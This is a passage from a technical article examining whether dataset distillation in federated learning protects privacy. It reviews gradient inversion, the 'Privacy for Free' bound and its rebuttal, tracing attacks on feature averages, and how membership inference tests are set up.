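# The Privacy of Distilled Synthetic Data in Federated Learning

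## Federated learning, dataset distillation and the privacy claim

Federated learning trains one machine learning model on data held by many separate parties, such as phones, hospitals or banks, without gathering the data in one place. Each party, called a client, sends a central server a result computed from its own records, and the server combines these results into a shared model. The result is usually a change to the model's weights, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network.

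In some federated learning methods, each client sends the server a small synthetic dataset instead of model updates. The client makes this dataset by compressing its private records, often into about ten artificial images per class, and the server trains the shared model on the datasets it receives. The compression technique, called dataset distillation, began as a way of shrinking training sets. People who design these methods often say the methods protect privacy, because no real record leaves the client and each artificial image is an abstract blend of many records.

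### One round, and what the updates give away

McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google introduced the term federated learning in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). They had phones in mind, because typed messages and personal photos make good training data but people have good reasons not to upload them. In each round of training, the server sends the current weights to a random fraction of the clients. Each of these clients trains the model for a few passes over its own records and returns the updated weights. The server averages them, giving clients with more records more influence, and starts the next round from the average. In a simpler variant, FedSGD, each client sends a single gradient, which gives the direction and amount by which each weight should move to reduce the model's error on that client's records.

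They based their privacy argument on data minimisation. An update can never contain more information than the raw data, and it generally contains much less. But they added that the benefit depends on what the update contains, and a footnote gives a case with hardly any benefit. If the model's input is a bare list of the words in a text, the gradient is non-zero exactly at the words the user has typed, so anyone who holds the gradient can read them off. They expected dense networks, where one update sums many gradients, to be harder to attack, though still not safe.

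Gradient inversion is the standard attack for reconstructing a client's image from the gradient it sends. The attacker starts with a guess, such as random noise, computes the gradient that guess would produce, and adjusts the guess to bring its gradient closer to the client's. After thousands of repetitions, the guess may resemble the client's image.

Some networks allow an exact calculation instead. If a network's first layer connects every input to every unit, and only one record in the batch activates a certain unit, the gradient for that unit's weights is the record multiplied by some number. The gradient for the unit's bias (its constant offset) is that same number, so dividing the first gradient by the second gives back the record. *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, 2026) extends this method by subtracting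 each recovered record's contribution from the gradient. This leaves other units with only one unrecovered record, which can be recovered the same way, and so on through the batch. A server that merely observed one round of FedSGD recovered 94 to 100 per cent of the images in ImageNet batches of up to 128, along with their labels.

That result holds for a particular kind of first layer and for clients that send one raw gradient. In *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025) tried the guess-and-adjust attack on modern image classifiers and object detectors. They judged reconstruction improbable in well-optimised configurations, even when the batch held a single image. They did not consider attackers who have a trained model of what the client's data look like, or servers that tamper with the network. The risk of sending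 updates therefore depends on the set-up, and an organisation that cannot tell which case applies to it may abandon federated learning. Valadi and colleagues describe a Swedish pilot in which two healthcare providers trained a shared model to predict readmission after heart failure. The national privacy regulator concluded that the weights might expose sensitive information to such attacks, and the providers did not extend the project, although Swedish regulators have since become more favourable to the technique. This history makes a method that sends no updates appealing.

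### Training the data instead of the model

In *Dataset Distillation*, Wang, Torralba and colleagues (2018) adapted model distillation, which transfers what a large model has learned into a smaller one. They kept the model the same and shrank the training data. In their best-known example, they compressed the 60,000 training images of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, into ten synthetic images, one per digit. After a few gradient steps on those ten images, a network with fixed starting weights came close to the accuracy it reached with the full dataset. The images only had to be useful for training, so they did not need to look like plausible digits.

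Write $\mathcal{T}$ for the real dataset and $\mathcal{S}$ for the synthetic one, the distilled set. The general goal is

$$\mathcal{S}^{*} = \arg\min_{\mathcal{S}} \; \mathcal{L}(\mathcal{S}, \mathcal{T}), \qquad |\mathcal{S}| \ll |\mathcal{T}|,$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ measures how poorly $\mathcal{S}$ stands in for $\mathcal{T}$ as training material. The unusual part is what the optimiser changes. Ordinary training holds the images still and adjusts the weights; distillation adjusts the pixels. The person running it fixes the size in advance, as a number of images per class.

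Methods differ mainly in their choice of $\mathcal{L}$, and Yu, Liu and Wang (2023), in a review also titled *Dataset Distillation*, sort them into three families. In performance matching, the original approach, one trains a network on the synthetic images, measures its error on the real ones, and changes the synthetic images to reduce that error. This takes a lot of computation because each change requires backpropagating through the whole training run.

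Parameter matching trains the same network on real and on synthetic data and adjusts the synthetic data to bring the two sets of weights closer together. Comparing the weights after a single training step amounts to making the two gradients similar, and is called gradient matching. Comparing them after many steps is called trajectory matching. *Dataset Distillation by Matching Training Trajectories* (Cazenavette, Wang and colleagues, 2022) introduced this method, which first trains "expert" networks on the real data and stores their weights along the way, then adjusts the synthetic images until a network trained on them ends up with weights close to the experts'.

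Distribution matching passes real and synthetic images through a network and adjusts the synthetic ones until the average features of each class match, without comparing training on the two sets. Yu and colleagues show that, for a simplified model with a random feature extractor, matching average features is approximately the same as matching gradients class by class.

Distillation methods of any family can start optimising the synthetic images from random noise or from real records picked at random from the private data. Yu and colleagues found that most used real records.

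### A round with distilled sets

*FedDM* (Xiong, Wang and colleagues, 2022) uses distribution matching to distill data for federated learning. At the start of each round, every client receives the current global weights and initializes its synthetic images with a few random real images from each class it holds. It then samples a network with weights close to the global ones, feeds it a batch of 256 real images and the synthetic images, and adjusts the synthetic pixels to bring the two sets' average features and outputs closer together. After 1,000 of these updates, the client uploads the synthetic images with their labels. The server pools the clients' sets and trains the global model on them. The images work well only near the weights used to make them, so clients distill new images with the updated weights in the next round.

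Xiong and colleagues treat the distilled set as a substitute for the client's training objective. A distilled set lets the server approximate the loss anywhere in the neighbourhood of a point, whereas a gradient gives only the slope at that point. They count this richer information as an advantage of their method, FedDM, and it did improve accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small colour photographs in ten classes, FedDM reached 69.66 per cent after 20 rounds, against 66.12 per cent for the best method that sent weights. However, sending more information is not obviously good for privacy.

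The saving in traffic was modest in the same experiment. Ten clients held nine classes each on average and sent ten images per class. Each image has 3 × 32 × 32 = 3,072 numbers, so one round of uploads took about 2.8 million numbers. The small network they trained has 320,010 weights, so uploading ten copies of it would take about 3.2 million. The saving grows with larger networks, because the images stay the same size while the number of weights increases.

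Goetz and Tewari (2020), in *Federated Learning via Synthetic Data*, had achieved much bigger savings two years earlier with a different method. Their client first computes the ordinary update, then optimises a few synthetic images so that a server training on them arrives at nearly the same update. Fifty synthetic digits and one scaling factor took 39,701 numbers, or 2.4 per cent of the 1,663,370 in a full update. The synthetic data in this design are a compressed gradient, so a server that decodes them has an approximation of the gradient that gradient inversion starts from.

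### The claim and an early doubt

The privacy claim comes in several versions of varying strength, one of which concerns how the synthetic samples look. Shao, Li and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of What to Share in Federated Learning*, describe the shared samples as "visually dissimilar from raw data" while keeping the patterns that training needs. Yu and colleagues write that synthetic samples need not look real, "potentially providing better privacy protection" than a selection of real ones. They add that an outsider can hardly reproduce the training result without the network's architecture and starting weights. This may protect against an eavesdropper, but not against the server, which knows both.

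A second version of the claim is that each synthetic image draws on many records, so any one record leaves only a faint trace. *Collaborative Synthetic Data Generation for Knowledge Transfer in Federated Learning* (2026) makes a similar argument for images sampled from aggregated statistics, saying that each step "dilutes per-record influence". An attack that tried to tell members of the training data from non-members scored 0.501, where 0.5 is chance. But the method also adds calibrated noise with a formal guarantee, so the score cannot show how much protection comes from dilution alone.

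Formal guarantees of that sort are rare. *Trustworthy Knowledge Distillation in Federated Learning* (Freire, Andrade and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies of federated methods that exchange predictions or similar signals computed on shared data, much of it synthetic. Around 30 based their privacy claim on the structure of the protocol, chiefly that raw data stay with the clients. Four used differential privacy. Only one of the 51 communicated distilled datasets, so these counts describe the wider field more than dataset distillation itself.

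In a short passage on future work in 2020, Goetz and Tewari suggested that synthetic data might reveal much more about what a client holds than gradients, which are hard for a person to interpret. They cited the distilled MNIST digits of Wang and colleagues, some of which anyone could recognise. They thought the blended labels on their own synthetic images, part one class and part another, might remove the problem, but they had not checked. They also suggested keeping every label probability away from zero, or learning the synthetic data with differential privacy.

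The recognisable 7 in that example, however, reveals nobody's handwriting if it is only an average 7. The harm would come from an image that reproduces distinctive features of one particular 7. An image that looks like static to a person may also still depend measurably on one record. In FedDM, clients upload their images class by class, so the server learns which classes each client holds without attacking anything, which could matter for a specialist clinic.

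According to Shao and colleagues, synthetic samples that preserve more of the original data produce better models but carry a greater privacy risk. *Secure Federated Data Distillation* (2025) proposes a defence to obscure the point-to-point correlation between distilled images and real ones, which presupposes that such a correlation exists.

### Neighbouring techniques

Several other techniques are described in similar terms to dataset distillation but have different risks. Core-set selection also replaces a large dataset with a small one, but it chooses real records, so the client sends raw private data. Xiong and colleagues compared the two on CIFAR-10, where the model reached 68.66 per cent accuracy with ten real images per class and 69.62 per cent with ten distilled ones. That is a small gain for a thousand optimisation steps per client per round, so much of the case for distilling rests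 on privacy.

Generative models, such as generative adversarial networks and diffusion models, learn the distribution of the data and can then produce any number of new samples, which are meant to look realistic. Distillation produces a few images meant only to train a model well, and usually optimises their pixels directly. Some distillation methods combine the two approaches by optimising the inputs to a pretrained generator, which then produces the images. Generators have their own privacy risk, since they can memorise training examples and reproduce them.

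Federated distillation, in its usual sense, is the method most easily confused with dataset distillation in federated learning. It grew out of model distillation. All participants have the same non-private dataset, often a public one. Each client runs its own model on this dataset and sends the predictions to the server, which trains the global model to imitate the combined predictions. The clients send nothing that resembles a private image, but their predictions also leak private information. Freire and colleagues cite work by Shi and colleagues in which the server used only the clients' predictions on public data to infer which records the clients had trained on and how their labels were distributed.

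### Who sees what

A leak needs someone to receive it, and in federated learning there are three candidates with very different views.

The server sees more than any other party. In FedDM, it receives each client's distilled set separately, knows which client sent it and which model weights that client used, and gets a new set distilled from the same records each round. Researchers usually assume an honest-but-curious server, which follows the protocol but tries to learn what it can from the messages it receives. A malicious server could alter the model to make clients reveal more, though Valadi and colleagues note that clients can detect such tampering.

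Designs differ in what they reveal to other clients. In FedDM, clients receive only the updated global weights, so any trace of another client's record has to survive both the distillation and the server's training to reach them. Other designs share the synthetic sets among the clients. Yu and colleagues describe one that does this to even out differences between the clients' data, which gives every client a view close to the server's.

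The third group consists of those who receive the final model, such as customers or phones that run the finished product. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Kairouz, McMahan and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes recipients who hold the weights (white-box access) from those who can only submit inputs and read the outputs (black-box access). Neither kind sees a distilled set, so a failed attack on the final model is weak evidence about what the server could have learned from the distilled images.

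### Membership inference, reconstruction and differential privacy

Membership inference means deciding whether a given record was in the private dataset. The attacker already has the record, but learning that it was in the dataset can still cause harm. If the dataset comes from a cancer clinic, for example, membership reveals a diagnosis. The likelihood ratio attack, LiRA, is a strong test of this kind. As *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (2026) notes, these attacks are grouped by what the attacker can access, and with distilled data the attacker may have the synthetic images as well as a model.

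Reconstruction means recovering the content of a particular private record, as when gradient inversion recovers a client's photograph. This is usually the harder task and the more alarming result, because the attacker starts without the record. A plausible image of the right class counts as reconstruction only if it matches a specific record more closely than general knowledge of the class would allow.

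Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee about an algorithm that involves randomness. Let $D$ and $D'$ be two datasets that differ in one record. An algorithm $A$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set $O$ of possible outputs,

$$\Pr[A(D) \in O] \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\, \Pr[A(D') \in O] + \delta.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and a tiny $\delta$, the presence of one record can raise the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of about 1.1, plus $\delta$. This bound holds against every attack, including ones not yet invented.

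How much the guarantee protects a client depends on the unit it covers and where the noise is added. Kairouz and colleagues define a stronger, user-level form in which $D$ and $D'$ differ by everything one client contributed. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) finds that studies of synthetic data made on the client protect only single examples, so someone with hundreds of records in the dataset gets less protection than the wording suggests. To protect against the server, the client has to add noise before the distilled set leaves, as FedDM's optional private version does during distillation. Noise added that early tends to reduce accuracy more than noise added by a trusted server.

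Researchers also use membership inference to check whether differential privacy limits leakage in practice. *Evaluating Differential Privacy Against Membership Inference in Federated Learning* (2026) does this with models from a genomics challenge run by NIST, the US standards agency. The challenge's "Low Privacy" tier set $\varepsilon$ at 200, which makes $e^{\varepsilon}$ about $7 \times 10^{86}$, so the guarantee rules out practically nothing.

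## Why averaging feature statistics should hide individual records

The averaging argument is most likely to hold for distribution matching, because that method's loss function compares only averages. If averaging many records protects any one of them, it should do so here.

### What the loss averages

The original version of the method comes from Zhao and Bilen (2021), in *Dataset Condensation with Distribution Matching*. Take one class with $n$ private images $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and $m$ synthetic images $s_1, \dots, s_m$. The method looks for the synthetic images that solve

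$$\min_{\mathcal{S}} \; \mathbb{E}_{\vartheta \sim P_\vartheta,\; \omega \sim \Omega} \left\| \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \psi_\vartheta(\mathcal{A}(x_i, \omega)) \;-\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \psi_\vartheta(\mathcal{A}(s_j, \omega)) \right\|^2 .$$

Here $\psi_\vartheta$ is the feature extractor, a neural network that turns an image into a list of numbers called features. Its weights $\vartheta$ are drawn from $P_\vartheta$, the distribution of an untrained network's random starting weights. $\mathcal{A}$ is an augmentation such as a crop or a rotation, and $\omega$ sets the crop or angle, which is the same for real and synthetic images. The first sum is the average of the private images' features, and the second is the average for the synthetic images. The loss is the squared distance between the two, averaged over random networks and augmentations.

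In practice the algorithm uses small batches, much as FedDM does, but it picks a new untrained network at each of its 20,000 steps on CIFAR-10. Each step uses 256 of the 5,000 private images in a class, so each image is used in about a thousand steps. Each image contributes 1/256 of the average in those steps and about 1/5,000 over the whole run.

The private images appear only inside the first sum, with equal weights, and no term compares a synthetic image with one particular real image. Gradient matching weights records less evenly. Zhao and Bilen show that the last-layer gradient it matches is a weighted average of features, with larger weights on images that the network currently gets wrong. An odd or mislabelled record would therefore have more influence than it would under equal weights. The argument that follows applies to distribution matching and may not hold for the other families.

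### From a small shift to a small leak

The formal version of the argument comes from Dong, Zhao and Lyu (2022), in *Privacy for Free*, which won an Outstanding Paper Award at ICML, one of the main machine learning conferences. It rests on three premises:

- The distilled set depends on the private records only through their average.
- Adding or removing one record among $n$ moves that average by about $1/n$.
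- When each of $m$ synthetic samples moves by about $1/n$, the model trained on them changes by an amount of order $m/n$.

If $m$ is much smaller than $n$, an attacker who studies the model should learn almost nothing about whether any one record was in the data.

Dong and colleagues prove this for a linear extractor, $\psi(x) = \theta x$, where $\theta$ is a matrix with $k$ rows of independent standard normal numbers. They leave out augmentation. A linear map of an average equals the average of the mapped images, so the loss simplifies to $\mathbb{E}\,\|\theta(\bar{x} - \bar{s})\|^2$, where $\bar{x}$ is the average private image and $\bar{s}$ the average synthetic one. Averaged over random $\theta$, the product $\theta^\top\theta$ is $k$ times the identity matrix, and the gradient for synthetic image $s_j$ comes out as

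$$-\frac{2k}{m}\,(\bar{x} - \bar{s}).$$

Nothing on the right depends on $j$. The optimiser pushes every synthetic image in the same direction by the same amount, and it stops when the two averages coincide. The finished images are therefore

$$s_j^{*} = s_j + (\bar{x} - \bar{s}),$$

where $s_j$ and $\bar{s}$ on the right are the starting images and their average.

For example, a CIFAR-10 class of 5,000 images, with pixel values between 0 and 1, might be distilled into 50. If the synthetic images start as random noise centred on zero, each finished image is its own noise pattern laid over a blurry average of the class. If they start as private photographs, distillation changes them only slightly. When a pixel typically varies by 0.25 across the class, the average of 50 random photographs differs from the class average by about $0.25/\sqrt{50} \approx 0.035$, so each finished image is one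 private photograph with a faint tint. Dong and colleagues recognise this leak and exclude the starting records from their bound.

Removing one photograph that was not a starting image changes the class average by at most 1/5,000, or 0.0002, at any pixel, and shifts each of the fifty synthetic images by the same amount. A shift of 0.0002 is about a twentieth of the step between neighbouring brightness levels in an 8-bit image, which is far too small to see. A computer can still register it, because 32-bit numbers near 0.5 are about $6 \times 10^{-8}$ apart.

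To get from the images to the model, Dong and colleagues assume that training picks the weights $w$ at random with probability

$$P(w \mid \mathcal{S}) = \frac{1}{K}\exp\Big(-\sum_{j=1}^{m} \ell(w, s_j)\Big),$$

where $\ell$ is the training loss and $K$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Weights that fit the synthetic images well are likely, and others are exponentially less so. They also assume that no image has a length (the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values) above $B$, and that the loss changes by at most $L$ for each unit of change in an image. Removing one record moves each synthetic image by at most $2B/n$, which changes the total loss over $m$ images by at most $2LBm/n$. From this they conclude that the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions of weights, which is the average logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, is of order $m/n$. With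 50 synthetic images for 5,000 real ones, $m/n$ is 0.01.

The order notation omits a large constant, however. Keeping the constants in the proof gives an upper bound of $4LBm/n$ on the logarithm of the ratio. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1, so $B$ can be as large as $\sqrt{3072} \approx 55$, and the bound for this class is about $2.2L$. $L$ must hold for every possible setting of the weights, and it may be large for a neural network. The proof shows that leakage shrinks as a class grows, but not that it is small for a class of 5,000. Dong and colleagues claim only the order of magnitude.

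### What the linear proof leaves out

Carlini, Feldman and Nasr replied within months in *No Free Lunch in "Privacy for Free"* (2022). They found that the baseline in the experiments was mismeasured, and they also objected to the theory on grounds that do not depend on that finding.

One objection is that the linear version of the method hardly distills anything. It shifts the starting images so that their average matches that of the private data. If the private data have been preprocessed to average zero, as is common, and the starting noise also averages zero, the method returns the noise unchanged. Carlini and colleagues argue that this shift could not perceptibly improve training over using the starting images as they are, so a proof about the linear version is uninformative about the method people use.

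Class averages help a classifier a little. When Dong and colleagues ran the linear version of distribution matching on CIFAR-10, starting from noise, models trained on the resulting images reached about 27 per cent accuracy, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. With neural networks as feature extractors, distribution matching reaches about 59 per cent from a synthetic set one per cent the size of the original data. Most of the gain over guessing therefore seems to come from information that the linear version does not transfer, and the proof does not cover how private that information is.

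Another objection is to the assumption that training picks weights at random, with a probability that falls exponentially as their loss rises. Choosing an output this way is a standard method of achieving differential privacy, known as the exponential mechanism, and its $\varepsilon$ is at most twice the range of the loss. If training worked like this, a model trained directly on the private records would be differentially private without any distillation. Dong and colleagues took the formula from earlier work that used it to design membership attacks, where a wrong assumption does not undermine any promise of protection. They defend it by pointing out that the optimiser and the hardware make every training run come out differently, but ordinary training does not sample from this particular distribution.

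Averaging still contributes to the proof. Applying the exponential mechanism directly to the records gives a bound that does not depend on the number of records, whereas distillation introduces the factor $m/n$. But without the assumed randomness in the weights, the proof gives no guarantee for this factor to tighten.

The bound also limits only what the trained model reveals, but in federated learning the server holds the distilled set itself. In the linear case, the server can average the synthetic images and get $\bar{x}$ exactly, whatever noise they started from. Two datasets that differ in one record almost always have different averages, so the event "the synthetic images average to this particular $\bar{x}$" has probability one for the first dataset and zero for the second. No value of $\varepsilon$ can then satisfy the definition of differential privacy unless $\delta$ is 1, which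 gives no privacy guarantee.

Real runs are less exact, since the algorithm samples networks and batches at random and stops before the match is perfect. This blurs the average, but nobody has measured the blur against the size of one record's contribution. *A Discrepancy-Based Perspective on Dataset Condensation* (Chen and Selvan, 2025) describes a method that uses the maximum size of that contribution to decide how much noise to add. One record among $N$ moves an average of features of length at most $c$ by no more than $2c/N$. A small shift means that little noise is needed to hide a record, but the record is hidden by the noise, not by the averaging. *SoK* (2025), a survey of data minimisation in machine learning, likewise concludes that distillation without explicit privacy constraints gives no formal guarantee against inference from the distilled examples.

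### Random networks and what they preserve

The extractors that people use are not linear, so Dong and colleagues extend the argument with a known result about random networks. Such networks roughly preserve distances: if two images are far apart as lists of pixels, their features are also far apart, and if the images are close, so are the features. For a network with one layer of random weights followed by a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, there are positive constants $a$ and $b$ such that

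$$a\,\|x - y\| \;\le\; \|\mathrm{ReLU}(\theta x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(\theta y)\| \;\le\; b\,\|x - y\|$$

for any images $x$ and $y$. They infer that matching features amounts to matching the images themselves.

An extractor that preserves distances keeps the details that identify a record. This conflicts with the usual explanation of why distilled data are private, which is that features are abstract and drop those details. Two different portraits get different features, and anyone who has the features can in principle tell which portrait they came from. A defender of the method therefore can't rely on both the proof, which requires extractors that keep the detail, and the intuition, which requires extractors that lose it. Zhao and Bilen wanted to keep the detail. They describe each random network as giving a "partial interpretation" of an image and the whole family as giving a complete one,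 which is why they draw a new network at every step.

The inference also has a gap, because distance preservation is about pairs of images and the loss is about averages. Suppose one pixel has centred values of $-1$ and $1$ in two private images, and another pixel is 0 in both. Both pairs of values average to 0. After a ReLU, the first pair becomes 0 and 1, which average to 0.5, while the second pair still averages to 0. So the average of non-linear features depends on how the records are spread out as well as on their mean. Dong and colleagues measured the distance between the average real image and the average synthetic image during distillation. It fell to around zero with a single ReLU layer, and more slowly with a convolutional network. But even if the two means agree, the synthetic images may contain other information about the records.

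Their own calculation for a ReLU layer suggests that the synthetic images contain more than the overall average of the private images. Each synthetic image moves towards its own weighted average of the private images, with weights that depend on the angle between the two. Similar images influence each other more than the formula implies, because they tend to switch on the same random units, whereas the calculation treats each unit as switching on independently for every image. The synthetic images are consistent with this. Dong and colleagues noticed that synthetic horses had different backgrounds and suggested that each one might be the average of a group of similar photographs, such as brown horses facing right on grass. If so, a record in a group of fifty has a weight of 1/50 rather than 1/5,000, and a photograph that resembles no other could form a group of its own.

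Chen and Selvan give the exact relation between the loss and the data. When one averages the squared gap over random networks $h$, the result equals the squared maximum mean discrepancy, a standard measure of the distance between two distributions, computed with the kernel

$$k(z, z') = \mathbb{E}_h\big[h(z)\,h(z')\big].$$

A kernel scores how similar two inputs are. If the random functions are linear, the kernel is the ordinary inner product and the loss reduces to the squared distance between the two means, which is the case Dong and colleagues' proof covers. For richer kernels, called characteristic kernels, the discrepancy is zero only if the two distributions are identical. The distribution of a finite private dataset is the list of its records and how often each occurs, so a perfect match under such a kernel would reproduce every private record.

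A perfect match is impossible when there are fewer synthetic images than distinct real ones. So with rich extractors, the small size of the distilled set and imperfect optimisation hinder copying, while averaging contributes little. The untrained networks in common use may not give a characteristic kernel, but designers of distillation methods want extractors that come close, because a closer match generally produces better training data.

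Later methods match more than the mean of the features. *Dataset Condensation with Latent Quantile Matching* (Wei, De Schepper and Mets, 2024) matches their quantiles instead, because two distributions with the same mean can still be very different. *M3D* (2023) aligns every moment of the feature distribution, including the average, the spread and the skew. Each moment is still an average of something, as the spread is an average of squares. The premise that a distilled set depends on the data "only through averages" therefore rules out very little, since enough averages describe a dataset completely.

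### How much a pile of averages gives away

An average can reveal one image to an attacker who already has the others. Suppose a class has two private images, the average value of some pixel is 0.4, and the attacker has the first image, where that pixel is 0.6. In the second image, the pixel must be $2 \times 0.4 - 0.6 = 0.2$. Repeating this for all 3,072 values recovers the second image exactly. The same subtraction works for a class of 5,000 if the attacker has 4,999 of the images and the average is precise enough. Few real attackers know that much, but differential privacy has to hold even against one who does.

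A second average removes the need to know the first image. Suppose the attacker knows that a pixel averages 0.4 across two images and that its square averages 0.2. The two values add up to 0.8 and their squares add up to 0.4, so the values must be 0.2 and 0.6. In the same way, the first $n$ power averages (of the values, their squares, their cubes and so on) determine any $n$ numbers, though not their order. The calculation becomes extremely sensitive to rounding when $n$ is large, so nobody would recover 5,000 images this way. But in principle, averaging over $n$ records gives no protection once the number of averages approaches $n$.

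For large classes, the practical question is whether an attacker can detect that a record was included in the average. In 2008, Homer and colleagues developed the first attack that did this, using exact averages of genetic data. Later work extended these attacks, often called tracing attacks, to averages with noise. *How Much Does Each Datapoint Leak Your Privacy?* (Azize and Basu, 2024) derives how well the best possible attack performs against an exact average.

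If a feature has standard deviation $\sigma$ across the population, one record shifts its average over $n$ records by about $\sigma/n$, while random sampling of the other records makes the average fluctuate by about $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. For 5,000 records, the shift is about a seventieth of the fluctuation, which is too small to detect from one feature. But the attacker has many features, and the record pushes each average toward its own value. Combining the evidence from $d$ independent features makes it stronger by a factor of $\sqrt{d}$.

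The resulting leakage score for a record $z$ is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{d}\frac{(z_j - \mu_j)^2}{\sigma_j^2},$$

where $\mu_j$ and $\sigma_j$ are the population mean and standard deviation of feature $j$. For a typical record each term of the sum is about 1, so the score is about $d/n$. Azize and Basu prove that, when $d$ and $n$ are both large, the score alone determines the success of the best attack.

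The table below applies their formulas to a typical record in a class of 5,000. The attack advantage is twice the amount by which the attack's accuracy exceeds 50 per cent, so 0 means the attack does no better than guessing and 100 means it is always right. The last column gives the share of members the attack identifies when it wrongly flags one non-member in a thousand.

| Independent averages released | Score $d/n$ | Attack advantage | Members found at 0.1% false accusations |
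|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.02 | 6% | 0.2% |
| 3,072 | 0.61 | 30% | 1.1% |
| 30,720 | 6.1 | 78% | 27% |

The middle row has 3,072 averages, one for each value in a CIFAR-10 image. Releasing one average image would carry less risk than this row shows, because neighbouring pixels are correlated and so provide far fewer than 3,072 independent pieces of evidence. The bottom row has as many averages as ten synthetic images have values. It is a worst case that assumes the optimiser packs that many independent averages into the images without error, which no real optimiser does.

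Distillation uses far more averages than that. A network of the kind Zhao and Bilen used turns a CIFAR-10 image into 2,048 features, so 20,000 networks produce about 41 million averages for each class. Most of these are redundant, and the server sees only the synthetic images fitted to them, so this count does not determine how much a real distilled set leaks. But the leak depends on $d/n$, and the premises about averaging do not limit $d$, so the fact that one record moves the average by $1/n$ is not enough to show that the record is hidden.

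The score also varies between records. A record that lies two standard deviations from the mean on every feature has four times the score of a typical one. Azize and Basu tested this with averages of 5,000 binary features over 1,000 records and found that the record farthest from the population mean was much easier to detect than the nearest one, as the formula predicts. Averaging therefore gives the least protection to people who are unusual for their class, and in a medical dataset they may also have the most to lose from being detected.

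In these results, the optimal attack uses the population's exact mean and spread, which favours the attacker. A real attacker has to estimate them from other data and does somewhat worse. The attacker also knows nothing about the other members of the class, which favours the defender, because an exact average gets its limited natural protection from this ignorance. Each member the attacker can identify and subtract reduces the effective $n$, until the problem is reduced to the two-image case.

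### Room for a few

Supporters of distillation sometimes argue instead that ten synthetic images cannot hold 5,000 real ones, so most of the private data must be gone. Ten CIFAR-10 images contain 30,720 numbers, while the 5,000 training images in a class contain 15.4 million, or 500 times as many. *SoK* counts this smaller volume of exposed data as a benefit of distillation because it protects the examples left out.

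But the size limit applies to the class as a whole. Ten synthetic images have room to store ten real ones exactly, or even forty, because synthetic pixels are usually 32-bit numbers and the original pixels are 8-bit. A distilled set could reproduce a handful of people's records completely, lose everyone else's, and still be within the limit. An attack that identified only those people would score barely above chance on average over the class. The size limit therefore does not guarantee that any particular person's record is safe, as a privacy claim should.

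Averaging in the loss discourages copying private images, because the average features of ten random images are usually a poor match for the average over a class of 5,000. This effect weakens as the class shrinks. With ten records and ten synthetic images, an exact copy of the private data matches perfectly under any feature extractor.

Carlini and colleagues tested the extreme case with two versions of CIFAR-10, one with a single image of class zero and the other with that image and a second. They ran distribution matching on each version, starting from random noise and producing the same number of synthetic images, and trained many classifiers on the results. An adversary then tried to identify which version had produced a given classifier. When only one image was present, all the synthetic images of that class derived from it, and when both were present, they carried information about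 both. The adversary could therefore tell the versions apart by a classifier's response to the second image, and it was right 100 per cent of the time. It had access only to the trained classifiers, which is less than a server would have.

This is consistent with the $m/n$ bound, which assumes far more real images than synthetic ones. But it shows that distribution matching is not differentially private, because differential privacy must hold for every pair of datasets that differ in one record, including tiny datasets. Classes this small are also plausible in federated learning. If a design fixes the number of synthetic images per class, as FedDM does, a client sends as many for a rare disease with two cases as for a common one with two thousand. The client could refuse to distill classes below some minimum size, but the $m/n$ bound can't be used to choose a safe threshold because its constants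 are unknown.

### An average over whom

The proof is stated in terms of the number of records, and whoever runs the distillation decides what counts as a record. In CIFAR-10, each record is a photograph of something like a frog or a truck, and the photographs are mostly unrelated. In medical data, records are often related. For example, a digitised tissue slide is too large for most networks, so researchers cut it into thousands of small patches and treat each patch as a training image.

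Suppose a hospital distills a class of 5,000 patches from 20 patients, with 250 patches each. Removing one patch moves the average by about 1/5,000, but removing one patient moves it by up to 1/20. If patches from the same patient look alike, the average is effectively taken over only 20 patients. With 100 independent features, the leakage score is then about $100/20 = 5$ for a patient, compared with 0.02 for a single patch among 5,000 unrelated ones. By the same formulas as before, the best attack's advantage rises from 6 per cent to about 74 per cent. These formulas are large-sample approximations, so the figure for 20 patients is rough, but the gap is too wide for that to change the conclusion.

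If the hospital distills each patient's slide separately, each average includes only one patient, so the synthetic images summarise one person's tissue. Similarly, when a phone distills its owner's photographs, averaging may hide a particular picture, but the result still describes the owner's life. Protecting the person in these cases would require a user-level guarantee. The ratio $m/n$ is the same whether the 5,000 patches come from 5,000 patients or from one, so it can't be used to detect this problem.

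## How membership inference tests are run and misread

Researchers can't calculate the leakage from a real distilled set with the formulas for averages, so they measure it by attacking the set, usually with membership inference. When the attack fails, people tend to conclude that the method is private. Several early distillation studies drew this conclusion from attack scores that would have looked almost as good if the client had sent real photographs.

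### The membership game

*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) defines membership inference as a game between a challenger and an attacker. The challenger draws a private dataset, trains a model on it and tosses a coin. On heads, the challenger picks a record from the dataset, and on tails a fresh record from the same source. The attacker receives the record with its true label, can query the model and collect more data from the same source, and then guesses whether the record came from the dataset.

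To test a distillation method, the challenger first distills the private dataset, then trains the model only on the distilled set. The attacker still has to say whether the record was in the private dataset.

Training a new model for every guess would take too long, so testers collect many guesses about one model. With CIFAR-10, they put each of the 50,000 training images in the private dataset with probability one half, then ask the attacker to guess whether each image was included. The attack advantage is the share of members the attacker flags as members minus the share of non-members flagged as members. An attacker who flags 55 per cent of members and 45 per cent of non-members is right 55 per cent of the time and has an advantage of 10 percentage points.

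### From a loss threshold to LiRA

The simplest attack uses the model's loss on the record, which is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model assigns to the true label. Training lowers the loss on the training records, so the attacker guesses "member" whenever the loss is below a threshold.

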